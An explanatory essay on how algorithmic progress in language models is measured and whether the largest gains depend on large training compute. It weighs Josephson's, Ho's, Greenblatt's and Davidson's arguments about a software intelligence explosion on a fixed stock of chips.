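# The evidence that algorithmic progress in AI depends on large-scale compute

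## Algorithmic progress and how it is measured in compute

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is a fall in the computation developers need to train a system to a given level of capability. It comes from better network designs, training procedures and ways of dividing computation between model size and data. Most published measurements also include the effect of better training data. Algorithmic progress and the growth of computing hardware together account for much of the improvement in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

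Researchers disagree about how separate algorithmic progress is from growth in compute. Some of the most valuable algorithmic changes seem to save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. An example is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that now dominates the field. The disagreement matters for forecasting because AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and nobody knows how far they could improve AI software without a growing supply of chips.

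### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training an ordinary language model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the network processes in training. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

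During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The average error is called the pretraining loss. Part of it cannot be eliminated, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers call this part the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the model's size, its data or its compute. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has the form

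L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

where E is the irreducible loss and A, B, p and q are constants to fit. If the developer divides the budget well between N and D, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, a·C^(−α). On logarithmic axes that is a straight line, and α is its steepness. The lines are shallow: with α = 0.10, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss.

An algorithmic improvement can be measured by the compute it saves. If reaching a certain loss used to take 10^21 FLOP and takes a quarter of that after a change to the network, the change is equivalent to having four times as much compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this reasoning to image recognition and used the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. They found that matching the best image classifier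 of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019.

### The 2024 estimate for language models

Most of the later argument starts from an estimate that compute requirements fall by about 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use. It multiplied N and D in the Hoffmann formula by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a parameter or a token counts for more in 2020 than in 2015. The fitted growth of those factors gives the rate of progress. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x.

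Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the trend across 2014 to 2023, which gave a total gain of about 22,000x. They called this extrapolation naive, and every gain they observed in their data was below 10,000x. Later papers often repeat the 22,000x figure, some with 2012 as the starting year. The figure combines gains from better algorithms and better data, which their method cannot separate, and it excludes everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

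The most important assumption in the preferred version is that progress depends only on the date, so an innovation is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Ho and colleagues also tried variants in which the steepness of the scaling law could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well, so the data could not show whether the assumption was correct. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the authors worked, warned in its summary of the paper that an innovation's value depends on model size, and cautioned against naively applying the fitted trend to small compute budgets.

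In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill pointed out that companies choose how much compute to spend after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can distort any estimate based on historical models. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the fit overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill called this a first pass because the two studies differ in many other ways. Under his analysis, the bias could go in either direction.

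Newer estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many capability tests on one scale and estimated about 6x a year by its main method. It had too few older models at different compute levels to check whether the gains varied with scale. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, a first author of the 2024 paper, gave a best guess of 10x a year for all of training, including better data, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He also reported that updated data had widened the interval around the original 3x estimate to 1.5x–64x.

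### Compute-equivalent gain

All these estimates describe progress in general. To measure the effect of a single innovation, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They compare two models trained with the same compute C, one with the technique and one without, and estimate C′, the training compute the model without the technique would need to match the other. The CEG is C′/C, so if that model would need five times the compute, the CEG is 5.

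This gives one number at one scale, and Davidson and colleagues left open how it would change at other scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the number with a function of compute, f(C), defined so that training with the new method on C/f(C) compute gives the same performance as training with the old method on C.

When both methods follow power laws, the function has a simple form. Let the old method's reducible loss be a·C^(−α) and the new one's b·C^(−β), with the same irreducible loss for both (a reasonable assumption if they train on the same text). Equal performance means

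a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)·C^α, and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

The constants a and b set the level of the gain, and the exponents determine whether it changes with scale. If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every compute budget. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute for as long as both power laws hold.

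In a hypothetical case with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the exponent on C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so 100,000 times more compute multiplies the gain by ten. If the gain is 2x at 10^18 FLOP, it is 20x at 10^23 FLOP.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain, α = 0.08 and β = 0.10 | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Gain if the exponents were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.5x | 2 × 10^15 | 2x |
| 10^16 | 0.8x | 1.3 × 10^16 | 2x |
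| 10^17 | 1.3x | 7.9 × 10^16 | 2x |
| 10^18 | 2x | 5 × 10^17 | 2x |
| 10^23 | 20x | 5 × 10^21 | 2x |

The new method is worse than the old one at the smallest compute budgets but twenty times as efficient at the largest, with no change to the method itself.

Papers measure the gain at different compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's compute, as the table does. Davidson and colleagues use the new method's compute, and in the same example their measure of the gain grows as C^0.25, so 100,000 times more compute multiplies it by about 18. Both measures are correct, but their values can't be compared directly.

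An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain grows with training compute, and scale-independent if its gain stays about the same. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, calls the two kinds "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent". A single figure for effective compute does not distinguish between them, a limitation that Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GATE*, their economic model of AI automation.

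Measures of algorithmic progress that ignore how a method's gain depends on compute can make old inventions look like new ones. Suppose a new method's gain over an old one grows as compute to the power of 0.2. If training budgets grow fourfold a year, roughly the historical pace, the gain rises by about 32% a year (4^0.2 ≈ 1.32). An observer who compares each year's models with the old method would record steady algorithmic progress, even if researchers had found nothing since the first year. That part of the progress would stop once budgets stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments are the most direct evidence of how much real measured progress is of this kind.

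### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over the research now done by people at AI companies and develop better software, making their successors more capable or cheaper to run. The successors would continue this work, and AI progress would become faster and faster even though the hardware stayed the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this scenario in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expect companies to keep adding hardware, but hold it constant to see what software could do alone.

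In this loop, better AI leads to more and better research, but the easy improvements go first and the remaining ones take more effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition for acceleration using an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If algorithmic efficiency doubles while outside inputs such as chips and human labour stay constant, what happens to the growth rate depends on how much efficiency researchers then add each month. If that amount more than doubles, the growth rate rises. If it exactly doubles, growth is steady and exponential, and if it less than doubles, the growth rate falls gradually towards zero.

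In this scenario, the fixed stock of chips has to train new models, test ideas (experiment compute) and run the AI researchers. A shortage could therefore slow progress at more than one point, and the two points that matter most for the dispute are easy to confuse.

### Realising a gain and discovering it

An algorithmic gain may be available only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability while A is below T, but once A reaches T, further improvements have no effect until compute increases. Real innovations need not have such a strict limit. In the table, a company limited to 10^23 FLOP keeps its twentyfold gain and misses only the additional gain that comes with more compute. It would also still benefit from a new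 idea to the extent that the idea helps at 10^23 FLOP.

The other possibility is that people or AI systems cannot find an idea, or confirm that it works, without large experiments. A team that tested the invented method only at 10^16 FLOP would find that it used about a quarter more compute than the old one, and would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to happen in practice. They write that limits on compute pose obstacles "not only to realizing efficiency gains but also to discovering them".

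An innovation that pays off only at large scale can sometimes be discovered without large-scale experiments. If a method's gain rose from 0.5x at 10^15 FLOP to 0.8x at 10^16 and 1.3x at 10^17, a team could extrapolate the trend without a large run. Gundlach and colleagues detected a difference in how steeply two network designs improve with scale using models of under 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. However, they knew in advance which designs to compare, and a trend may not continue at larger scales. Sanderson and colleagues use "compute-dependent" to describe the scale at which an innovation pays off, and they state that researchers may often first identify such innovations in smaller experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that scale does help discovery, because when a new method's advantage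 is large enough, even a badly tuned version beats a well-tuned old method, so noticing the advantage takes less skill.

An innovation that brings the same 1.5x gain at every scale may still have required large tests, because nobody knew beforehand that the gain would hold in a large model. Loss curves at several compute budgets can show at which scales an innovation helps, but only the history of the research can show how much compute its discovery took, including which experiments the researchers ran, how large they were, and how many promising ideas failed in larger models. Evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute therefore doesn't show that its inventors needed a large experiment to find it.

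## The case that the largest gains need large compute

Two essays in Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, argue that a fixed supply of compute would hold back AI systems working on AI software. Henry Josephson, then a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), wrote one as a guest in May 2025. Anson Ho wrote the other in February 2026. The newsletter publishes informal opinion, and Epoch AI notes that the posts represent only their authors' views.

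The essays rest on different evidence. Josephson draws on the Chicago study by Sanderson and colleagues, which he co-authored, and stresses how hard it is to find large gains without compute. Ho draws mainly on the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues and focuses more on gains that a company can't realise without larger training runs.

### Josephson's argument

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, asks whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, automated researchers could test ideas with little compute, and a fixed stock of chips would be a much smaller obstacle than if the best ideas look useless until they are tested at large scale. His team reviewed published papers and ran some small training experiments. He concludes that researchers could not have reached the largest advances just by scaling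 up something that worked in a small model, and that these advances took "large amounts of compute to develop and validate".

He argues that changes such as the transformer help little or even do harm at small scale, but cut the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Other improvements help at every scale, and he expects these to continue even if hardware were frozen. His team combined three of them in a small model for a gain of about 3.5x. But he considers such gains minor compared with the scale-dependent ones, which are rare and hard to verify. Nearly all the scale-dependent innovations his team found were the transformer and its derivatives. The speed of a software intelligence explosion would therefore depend on how easily AI systems could find more scale-dependent innovations.

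This argument covers both realising gains and discovering them. The claim about discovery needs evidence of how researchers found the large innovations, and Josephson's post contains little of it.

Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments at the scale of the largest models. Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies now consider small are enormous by older standards. One might use dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and still be small beside the training of GPT-4. He thinks such mid-scale experiments, together with theory and good judgement, are probably enough to identify promising scale-dependent innovations.

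The numbers support his point that "small" experiments have become much larger. A hundred H100s running for a day at 40% of their peak speed perform about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 150 times the largest training run in the original transformer paper. But the reply also weakens his case, because if mid-scale experiments are enough, companies don't need near-frontier experiments to make discoveries, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep running mid-scale ones. Compute would then limit discovery more tightly only if useful experiments had to keep growing.

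### Ho's argument

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He suggests that better data probably accounts for much of the gain, and that the rest may come largely from a few scale-dependent innovations that became more valuable as companies trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in their analysis to replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer and to dividing compute better between model size and data.

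If that is right, the usual models of a software intelligence explosion contain an error. Those models depend on a parameter r, which measures the returns to software research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Ho points out that these comparisons credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. Suppose total research effort doubles in a year while measured efficiency triples. Then 2^r = 3, and r is about 1.6, which implies an explosion. But if a factor of 2 came from using existing innovations at larger scale, research produced only the remaining factor of 1.5, and r is about 0.6, which implies a slowdown.

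Ho also describes a correction in the other direction. Many estimates of r assume efficiency improves about 3x a year, and he now thinks 10x is closer. He writes that this should raise r several-fold, although by his definition of r it would only roughly double, because log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. Ho does not calculate the combined effect of the two corrections.

Ho sees several ways around the limit. Researchers might find innovations with much larger gains at today's scale, or a great many scale-independent ones. He suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but accepts that AI researchers far more capable than humans might succeed. Companies might also make rapid progress through better data, by building better reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Nobody knows how much the gains from these environments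 depend on training compute. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

He concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before looking into the question, but that compute bottlenecks are not strong enough to rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI systems have automated AI research. That much progress would take five years at his estimate of the current pace. The probability is a personal judgement, and he calls the evidence for the bottleneck shaky.

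His argument is mostly about realising gains. In a note, he treats compute for experiments as a separate bottleneck, because researchers may need a large run to learn whether an idea works even if it came from small-scale work. For instance, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

### How the Chicago study classified innovations

Sanderson and colleagues classify innovations as compute-independent or compute-dependent by comparing each new method with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. They call a method compute-independent if the improvement is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if it is small or negative at the baseline and large at the higher level. They then estimate each method's compute-equivalent gain from published results.

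Most of the methods concern attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate each token to the others. Sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and FlashAttention reorganises the calculation to suit the memory of a graphics chip (GPU). A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. Rotary embeddings encode the order of the tokens, and layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

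| Innovation | Class in the study | Estimated gain in training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50x |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 2–4x |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | about 1.7x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | about 1.7x |

The pattern in the table is the main support for Josephson's claim that the largest gains depend on scale. But the classification rule requires measurements at two levels of compute, and Sanderson and colleagues mostly relied on other evidence. For the transformer, they cite a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. They class mixture of experts as dependent because it is used mainly in the largest models, where developers expect its gain to be greatest. They put multi-query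 attention in the same class because it became popular as models grew. Popularity in large models is weak evidence. A developer may skip a useful method in a small model because the savings would be too small to justify the work.

Sparse attention is classed as compute-dependent because it is most valuable for very long texts, which usually take a lot of compute to process. But input length and training compute are different quantities. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), which introduced the method, Child and colleagues trained a network of only 3 million parameters on audio sequences more than a million steps long.

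### Where the estimates come from

The transformer's 20–50x comes from the paper that introduced it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained a base model with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and a big one with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. They compared both with older translation systems, using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. Sanderson and colleagues divide the training cost of an older system by that of a transformer with a similar or better score:

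7.7 × 10^19 / 3.3 × 10^18 ≈ 23

1.2 × 10^21 / 2.3 × 10^19 ≈ 52

They describe the system in the upper calculation as the best older one for translating English into French, but 7.7 × 10^19 is the training compute for an English–German system. This matters because the base transformer easily beat the older systems in German but scored 38.1 in French, below every older system with a listed French score.

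A larger problem is that both older systems are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained models. Here, training an ensemble took eight times as much compute as training a single model of the same design, but raised the BLEU score by only about one point, from 25.2 to 26.4 in German and from 40.5 to 41.3 in French. Much of the 20–50x therefore comes from the extra compute used to train ensembles.

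The 20–50x figure is not a like-for-like measurement, and comparisons with single models give smaller ratios. In German, the older single models with listed training compute took 2.9 to 7 times as much as the base transformer. In French, they took 4.3 to 6.5 times as much as the big transformer. These ratios understate the gain, because the transformers also scored higher and the older designs would have needed more compute to match those scores. The exact gain can't be calculated from the table.

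The figures also can't show that the gain grows with compute, though it may well do so. The 23x and 52x come from different languages as well as different model sizes, and among single models the gain doesn't clearly rise from the smaller transformer to the bigger one. The calculation does show that the transformer already had a substantial advantage in runs that took eight GPUs between 12 hours and three and a half days, which fits poorly with the idea that its benefits appear only with large amounts of compute.

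The estimates for the other methods have similar weaknesses. The upper figure for mixture of experts, 11x, comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Sanderson and colleagues consider the lower figure, 7x, more reliable. It comes from *Switch Transformers* (2021), in which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer found that a network with 64 experts needed 60,000 training steps to match the performance an ordinary network reached in 450,000, a 7.5-fold saving. The ordinary network had 223 million parameters, so the more reliable estimate for this supposedly large-scale innovation comes from a small model.

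Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 4.8x gain from sparse attention by multiplying two ratios that have different baselines. Child and colleagues' sparse model matched Transformer-XL, an older model with more than twice as many parameters, which gives a factor of 2. Each of the sparse model's training steps took 0.55 units of time, compared with 1.31 for a version of the same network with ordinary attention, which gives a factor of about 2.4. Comparing only these two versions of the network, the gain is about 2.4x, with slightly better accuracy for the sparse one. The upper estimate of 7x is the speed-up of a newer form of sparse attention, which measures time rather than the compute needed to reach a certain loss.

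The 1.7x figure for rotary embeddings is no firmer. Sanderson and colleagues divide the 110 million parameters of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, by the 65 million of a model with rotary embeddings that performed about as well. *RoFormer* (2021), which introduced the technique, reports no experiments on a model with 65 million parameters. It compares BERT with a version that differs only in how it encodes positions. The new version's loss fell faster, and after further training on specific tasks it did better than BERT on three of six language tests and worse on the other three. These results don't establish a 1.7x gain, though rotary embeddings may provide one.

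### The experiments

Sanderson and colleagues also trained their own models to check the classification. In the original version of the study, which Josephson's post draws on, they trained a smaller version of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps and changed one component at a time. The post gives the model's size as about 165 million parameters, but the settings in the paper imply about 51 million. At the smaller size, training on 13 billion tokens took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per run.

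That is slightly more compute than the base transformer took to train in 2017. The runs that represent low compute in these experiments are therefore as large as one of the two runs behind the transformer's supposed large-scale gain.

Layer normalisation gave a gain of 2.2–2.4x, and rotary embeddings gave 1.4–1.5x. FlashAttention's gain was calculated as only 0.7–0.8x, although it left the loss unchanged and shortened training from 330 minutes to 250. This figure is too low because the team estimated compute by multiplying the number of training steps by the percentage of the GPU's peak speed in use, and left out how long each step took. FlashAttention used the GPU more fully, at 15.0% instead of 11.3%, but for less time, so the total compute was almost the same. Including the time per step puts its gain in FLOP at about 1x, with a 24% saving in time, and raises the combined gain of the three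 methods from about 3.1x to about 3.5x, the figure in Josephson's post.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that these experiments could not support the post's main conclusion. They included only one supposedly dependent method, multi-query attention, which had a gain of 0.91x. Its purpose is to make a trained model cheaper to run, not to reduce its loss, and the team did not measure running costs. (The team had also tried a simple version of sparse attention, with a result of about 0.5x, but left it out of the main results because of problems with the implementation.)

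The objection is correct, and the study's own survey of earlier work strengthens it. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer introduced in 2019, cut the time to generate each token twelvefold, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, on a translation model that was small by current standards. The benefit already existed at small scale, even if few people needed it yet.

Sanderson and colleagues added sparse attention and a larger model in the revised version. The experiments still measure only training, so they do not test the main benefit of multi-query attention.

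| Method | Gain at about 50M parameters | Gain at about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.673x | 0.931x |
| Sparse attention | 0.515x | 0.964x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues read the rising figures as consistent with methods that pay off mainly at high compute. But both figures are below 1x, which means that multi-query attention increased the compute needed. Even at 110 million parameters, the baseline needs only 93% as much compute as the model with multi-query attention to reach the same performance. The penalty shrinks as the model grows. It might turn into a gain in larger models, or the figure might level off near 1x, as it would if the method hurt only very small networks. Results from two model sizes aren't enough to tell which.

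The results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both methods finish with a lower loss than the baseline, but their gains are below 1x. Under the study's definition, a method that reaches a lower loss with the same compute should have a gain above 1x.

Sanderson and colleagues call the three methods compute-independent, which should mean a similar gain at each model size, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. That decline can't credibly be extrapolated to much larger models, because at the same rate the methods would become harmful at about 220 million parameters, and developers use rotary embeddings, FlashAttention and some form of normalisation in models thousands of times larger.

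Extending the rising trends also gives implausible results. If compute grows in proportion to model size, 100,000 times more compute would bring a gain of about 100x from multi-query attention and about 9,000x from sparse attention, far more than anyone claims. The changes between 50 and 110 million parameters are too large to reflect how these methods behave across the whole range of scales, and may have more to do with the choice of training settings. The experiments do show that some methods help small models and that a method's measured gain can change considerably between two sizes, but they don't show a gain at any size from a method that supposedly depends on compute.

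### The 99% figure

Josephson makes a much stronger claim in his post than any in the study. He writes that scale-dependent innovations account for the vast majority, "perhaps ~99%", of the cumulative compute-equivalent gain in the history of the field, but he gives no calculation.

A number like this can be derived from the estimates in the original version of the study, which put the transformer at 10–50x, sparse attention at 4.84x and mixture of experts at 7–11x. If we take the geometric mean of each range, the dependent methods multiply to about 950x and the independent ones to about 8x. The figure may come from dividing 950 by the sum of the two, 958, which gives 99%. But the gains multiply rather than add, so the total is about 7,600x. Removing the dependent methods eliminates 99.9% of that total, and removing the independent ones eliminates 87%. These percentages add up to more than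 100%, so they can't be read as shares of the total.

Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, the dependent methods account for about 77% of the total. With the like-for-like figures of 3–7x for the transformer, 2.4x for sparse attention and 7.5x for mixture of experts, their share falls to about 68%.

These percentages depend heavily on which methods are labeled scale-dependent. If only the transformer counted, the share under the original estimates would be about 35%. The calculation also covers only seven methods, which the team chose because they were well known or appeared repeatedly in successful models. It leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and the many small improvements that companies don't publish.

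## The case that small experiments are enough

Greenblatt's broader objection to Josephson's argument applies even if the best improvements are worth far more in large models than in small ones. He argues that, with a fixed stock of chips, what matters is whether researchers can find improvements that work at large scale by running mostly small experiments.

### Predicting large gains from small runs

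Greenblatt rejects Josephson's claim that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose training runs used around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than frontier training runs in 2025. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^19 operations in about seven hours. Greenblatt suspects that the inventors first noticed each advance with 5 to 100 times less compute than the published runs used. The larger runs helped to confirm the results, but he thinks careful extrapolation from smaller ones could probably have confirmed them too.

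These runs were tiny by 2025 standards, but the transformer's were not tiny for their time. The older single models in the original paper's comparison used only a few times as much compute as the transformer, so its inventors tested it at close to the full scale of the systems it replaced. The transformer's history shows that an idea found in a 10^19 FLOP run can still be useful at 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted this in 2017, and the original paper contains no forecast for much larger models.

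Greenblatt himself warns that the three cases are unrepresentative. The Chicago study chose them because they were large single advances. Large advances are easier to notice, so researchers tend to find them early and with little compute. Such advances are also more likely to help across a wide range of scales. Bigger experiments probably helped refine the versions in current models, although nobody outside the companies knows how much those refinements add. Greenblatt finds it plausible that the methods companies now keep secret are much less predictable than the famous ones. The remaining questions are how predictable gains are, whether researchers can tell in advance which ones they can predict, and whether enough areas of research are predictable to sustain progress.

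Multi-query attention is the clearest case of a predictable gain, because its main benefit follows from arithmetic. When a transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. It stores a separate set for each attention head, one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side. A hypothetical model with 96 layers, 96 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, has to store about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.4 gigabytes for a text of 2,000 tokens. With multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which cuts the total for that text to about 98 megabytes. An engineer can calculate this saving before anyone trains the model, and needs experiments only to check how much quality the model loses.

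For most other methods, researchers have to fit a trend to small runs and extend it. OpenAI did this successfully when it predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was forecasting one recipe, and a research team usually has to choose between two. If the two recipes' losses differ by about a percent, a small error in either trend can reverse their ranking. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues found usable scaling laws in models of only 4 to 34 million parameters after very thorough tuning, but their long-range extrapolations were unreliable. In *ScAn-Bench* (2026), no single forecasting procedure was best for both language models and vision-language models at 20 times the compute.

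Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the same difficulty to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He said researchers have long lists of ideas and test them at successively larger scales. The hard part is deciding which ideas to pursue, because "you never actually know if the trend will hold", and some changes that help small models hurt large ones.

Douglas describes ideas that look good in a small run and then disappoint, whereas Josephson fears that researchers will discard a valuable idea because it looks useless in a small run. A company can catch the disappointing ideas by testing in stages, but the later stages take a lot of compute. Suppose a team tries 1,000 ideas at 10^21 FLOP each, takes the best 30 to 10^23 FLOP and the best three of those to 10^25. Nearly all of its experiments are small, but the three largest use 88% of the compute. If better forecasts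 let the team take only one idea to the last stage, the total falls by about 60%. Skill at prediction would therefore be very valuable on a fixed stock of chips, but a research programme made up "mostly" of small experiments can still use most of its compute on large ones. Staged testing also doesn't recover the ideas that the team wrongly drops at the start.

Greenblatt thinks compute matters. He guesses that if companies had a fifth of their compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast with human researchers. He guesses it would be about 3.5 times slower with fully automated research, because the AI researchers need chips too.

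### Near-frontier experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms become more efficient. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments and its largest training run takes 10^26 FLOP. It can run 1,000 experiments a year at 1% of that size, or 10^24 FLOP each. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, it can train 10,000 models a year as good as the earlier 1,000, but it can still run only 1,000 experiments of 10^24 FLOP. A sceptic could say that only experiments of this size matter, because the results of smaller ones may not carry over to the largest models.

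Davidson rejects this reply for two reasons. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute, as Greenblatt also argues. In the ten years before Davidson wrote, the largest training runs also grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments over time. Davidson argues that progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, and he sees no sign that it did.

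Davidson was less sure of this history when readers questioned it. One pointed out that a company whose largest model costs $100 million instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of that model. Davidson answered that companies seemed to have expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident. He guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments a typical company could run had become only "a bit smaller" over the decade. Meanwhile, research labour had grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and falling average quality. If those guesses are right, extra researchers could easily have made up for a mild shortage of large experiments, so the lack of a slowdown is little evidence of what a severe shortage would do.

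A slowdown would also be hard to detect, because the updated interval around Ho's estimate is too wide to show reliably whether the rate of progress had fallen by a third or a half.

Josephson points out that "small" experiments are now enormous by older standards. Progress may also have stayed steady, then, because the typical experiment kept growing in absolute terms, even as it shrank relative to the largest models. If companies had no new chips, they could make experiments larger only by running fewer of them.

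Davidson conceded a related point in response to Josephson's article. If most breakthroughs bring bigger gains at higher compute, he wrote, the pace of algorithmic progress may have held up only because companies kept moving to larger scales, and research would run into much steeper diminishing returns once compute stopped growing. He treated this as a separate problem from the shortage of compute for experiments. But it also undercuts his historical argument, because discovery could have slowed without changing measured progress if larger training runs raised the value of earlier discoveries.

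Developers still build on the transformer and mixture of experts, which is evidence against the near-frontier view. If researchers could learn nothing from results at one scale about runs a hundred times larger, these discoveries from 2017 would be useless today. A milder version of the view, in which old ideas keep their value but each new one takes a larger run to confirm, is easier to defend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

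If a company's stock of chips stops growing, its largest training run stops growing too, so the company could do about as many near-frontier experiments each year as before. But if each improvement takes more experiments to find than the last, and only near-frontier experiments are useful, that constant number will yield less and less progress each year unless AI researchers learn much more from each experiment.

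### Other routes to progress

Davidson thinks AI progress may depend more on the most productive approach available than on the scarcest input. If compute for experiments runs short, researchers might extrapolate from small runs or design much better experiments. They might also improve scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model use tools and work through long tasks, or set up a loop in which AI systems produce better training data for their successors. The usual argument that a shortage of compute would stop progress holds only if the shortage blocks all of these routes.

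Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the past may understate such alternatives. Companies may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because their compute was growing, which made those algorithms more useful. If compute were fixed for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This would also answer Ho, who suspects that large gains at today's scale are hard to find, or people would have found them already. People may not have looked very hard while they could expect ten times as much compute a few years later.

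All this gives reason to doubt the bottleneck, but it is not evidence that a way around it exists. Davidson doesn't estimate how far any single route could go. The routes also overlap, since better experimental design and extrapolation still require experiments, and AI systems use compute to generate training data and check whether it helps. For a software intelligence explosion, a route would have to keep progress accelerating, possibly over several orders of magnitude.

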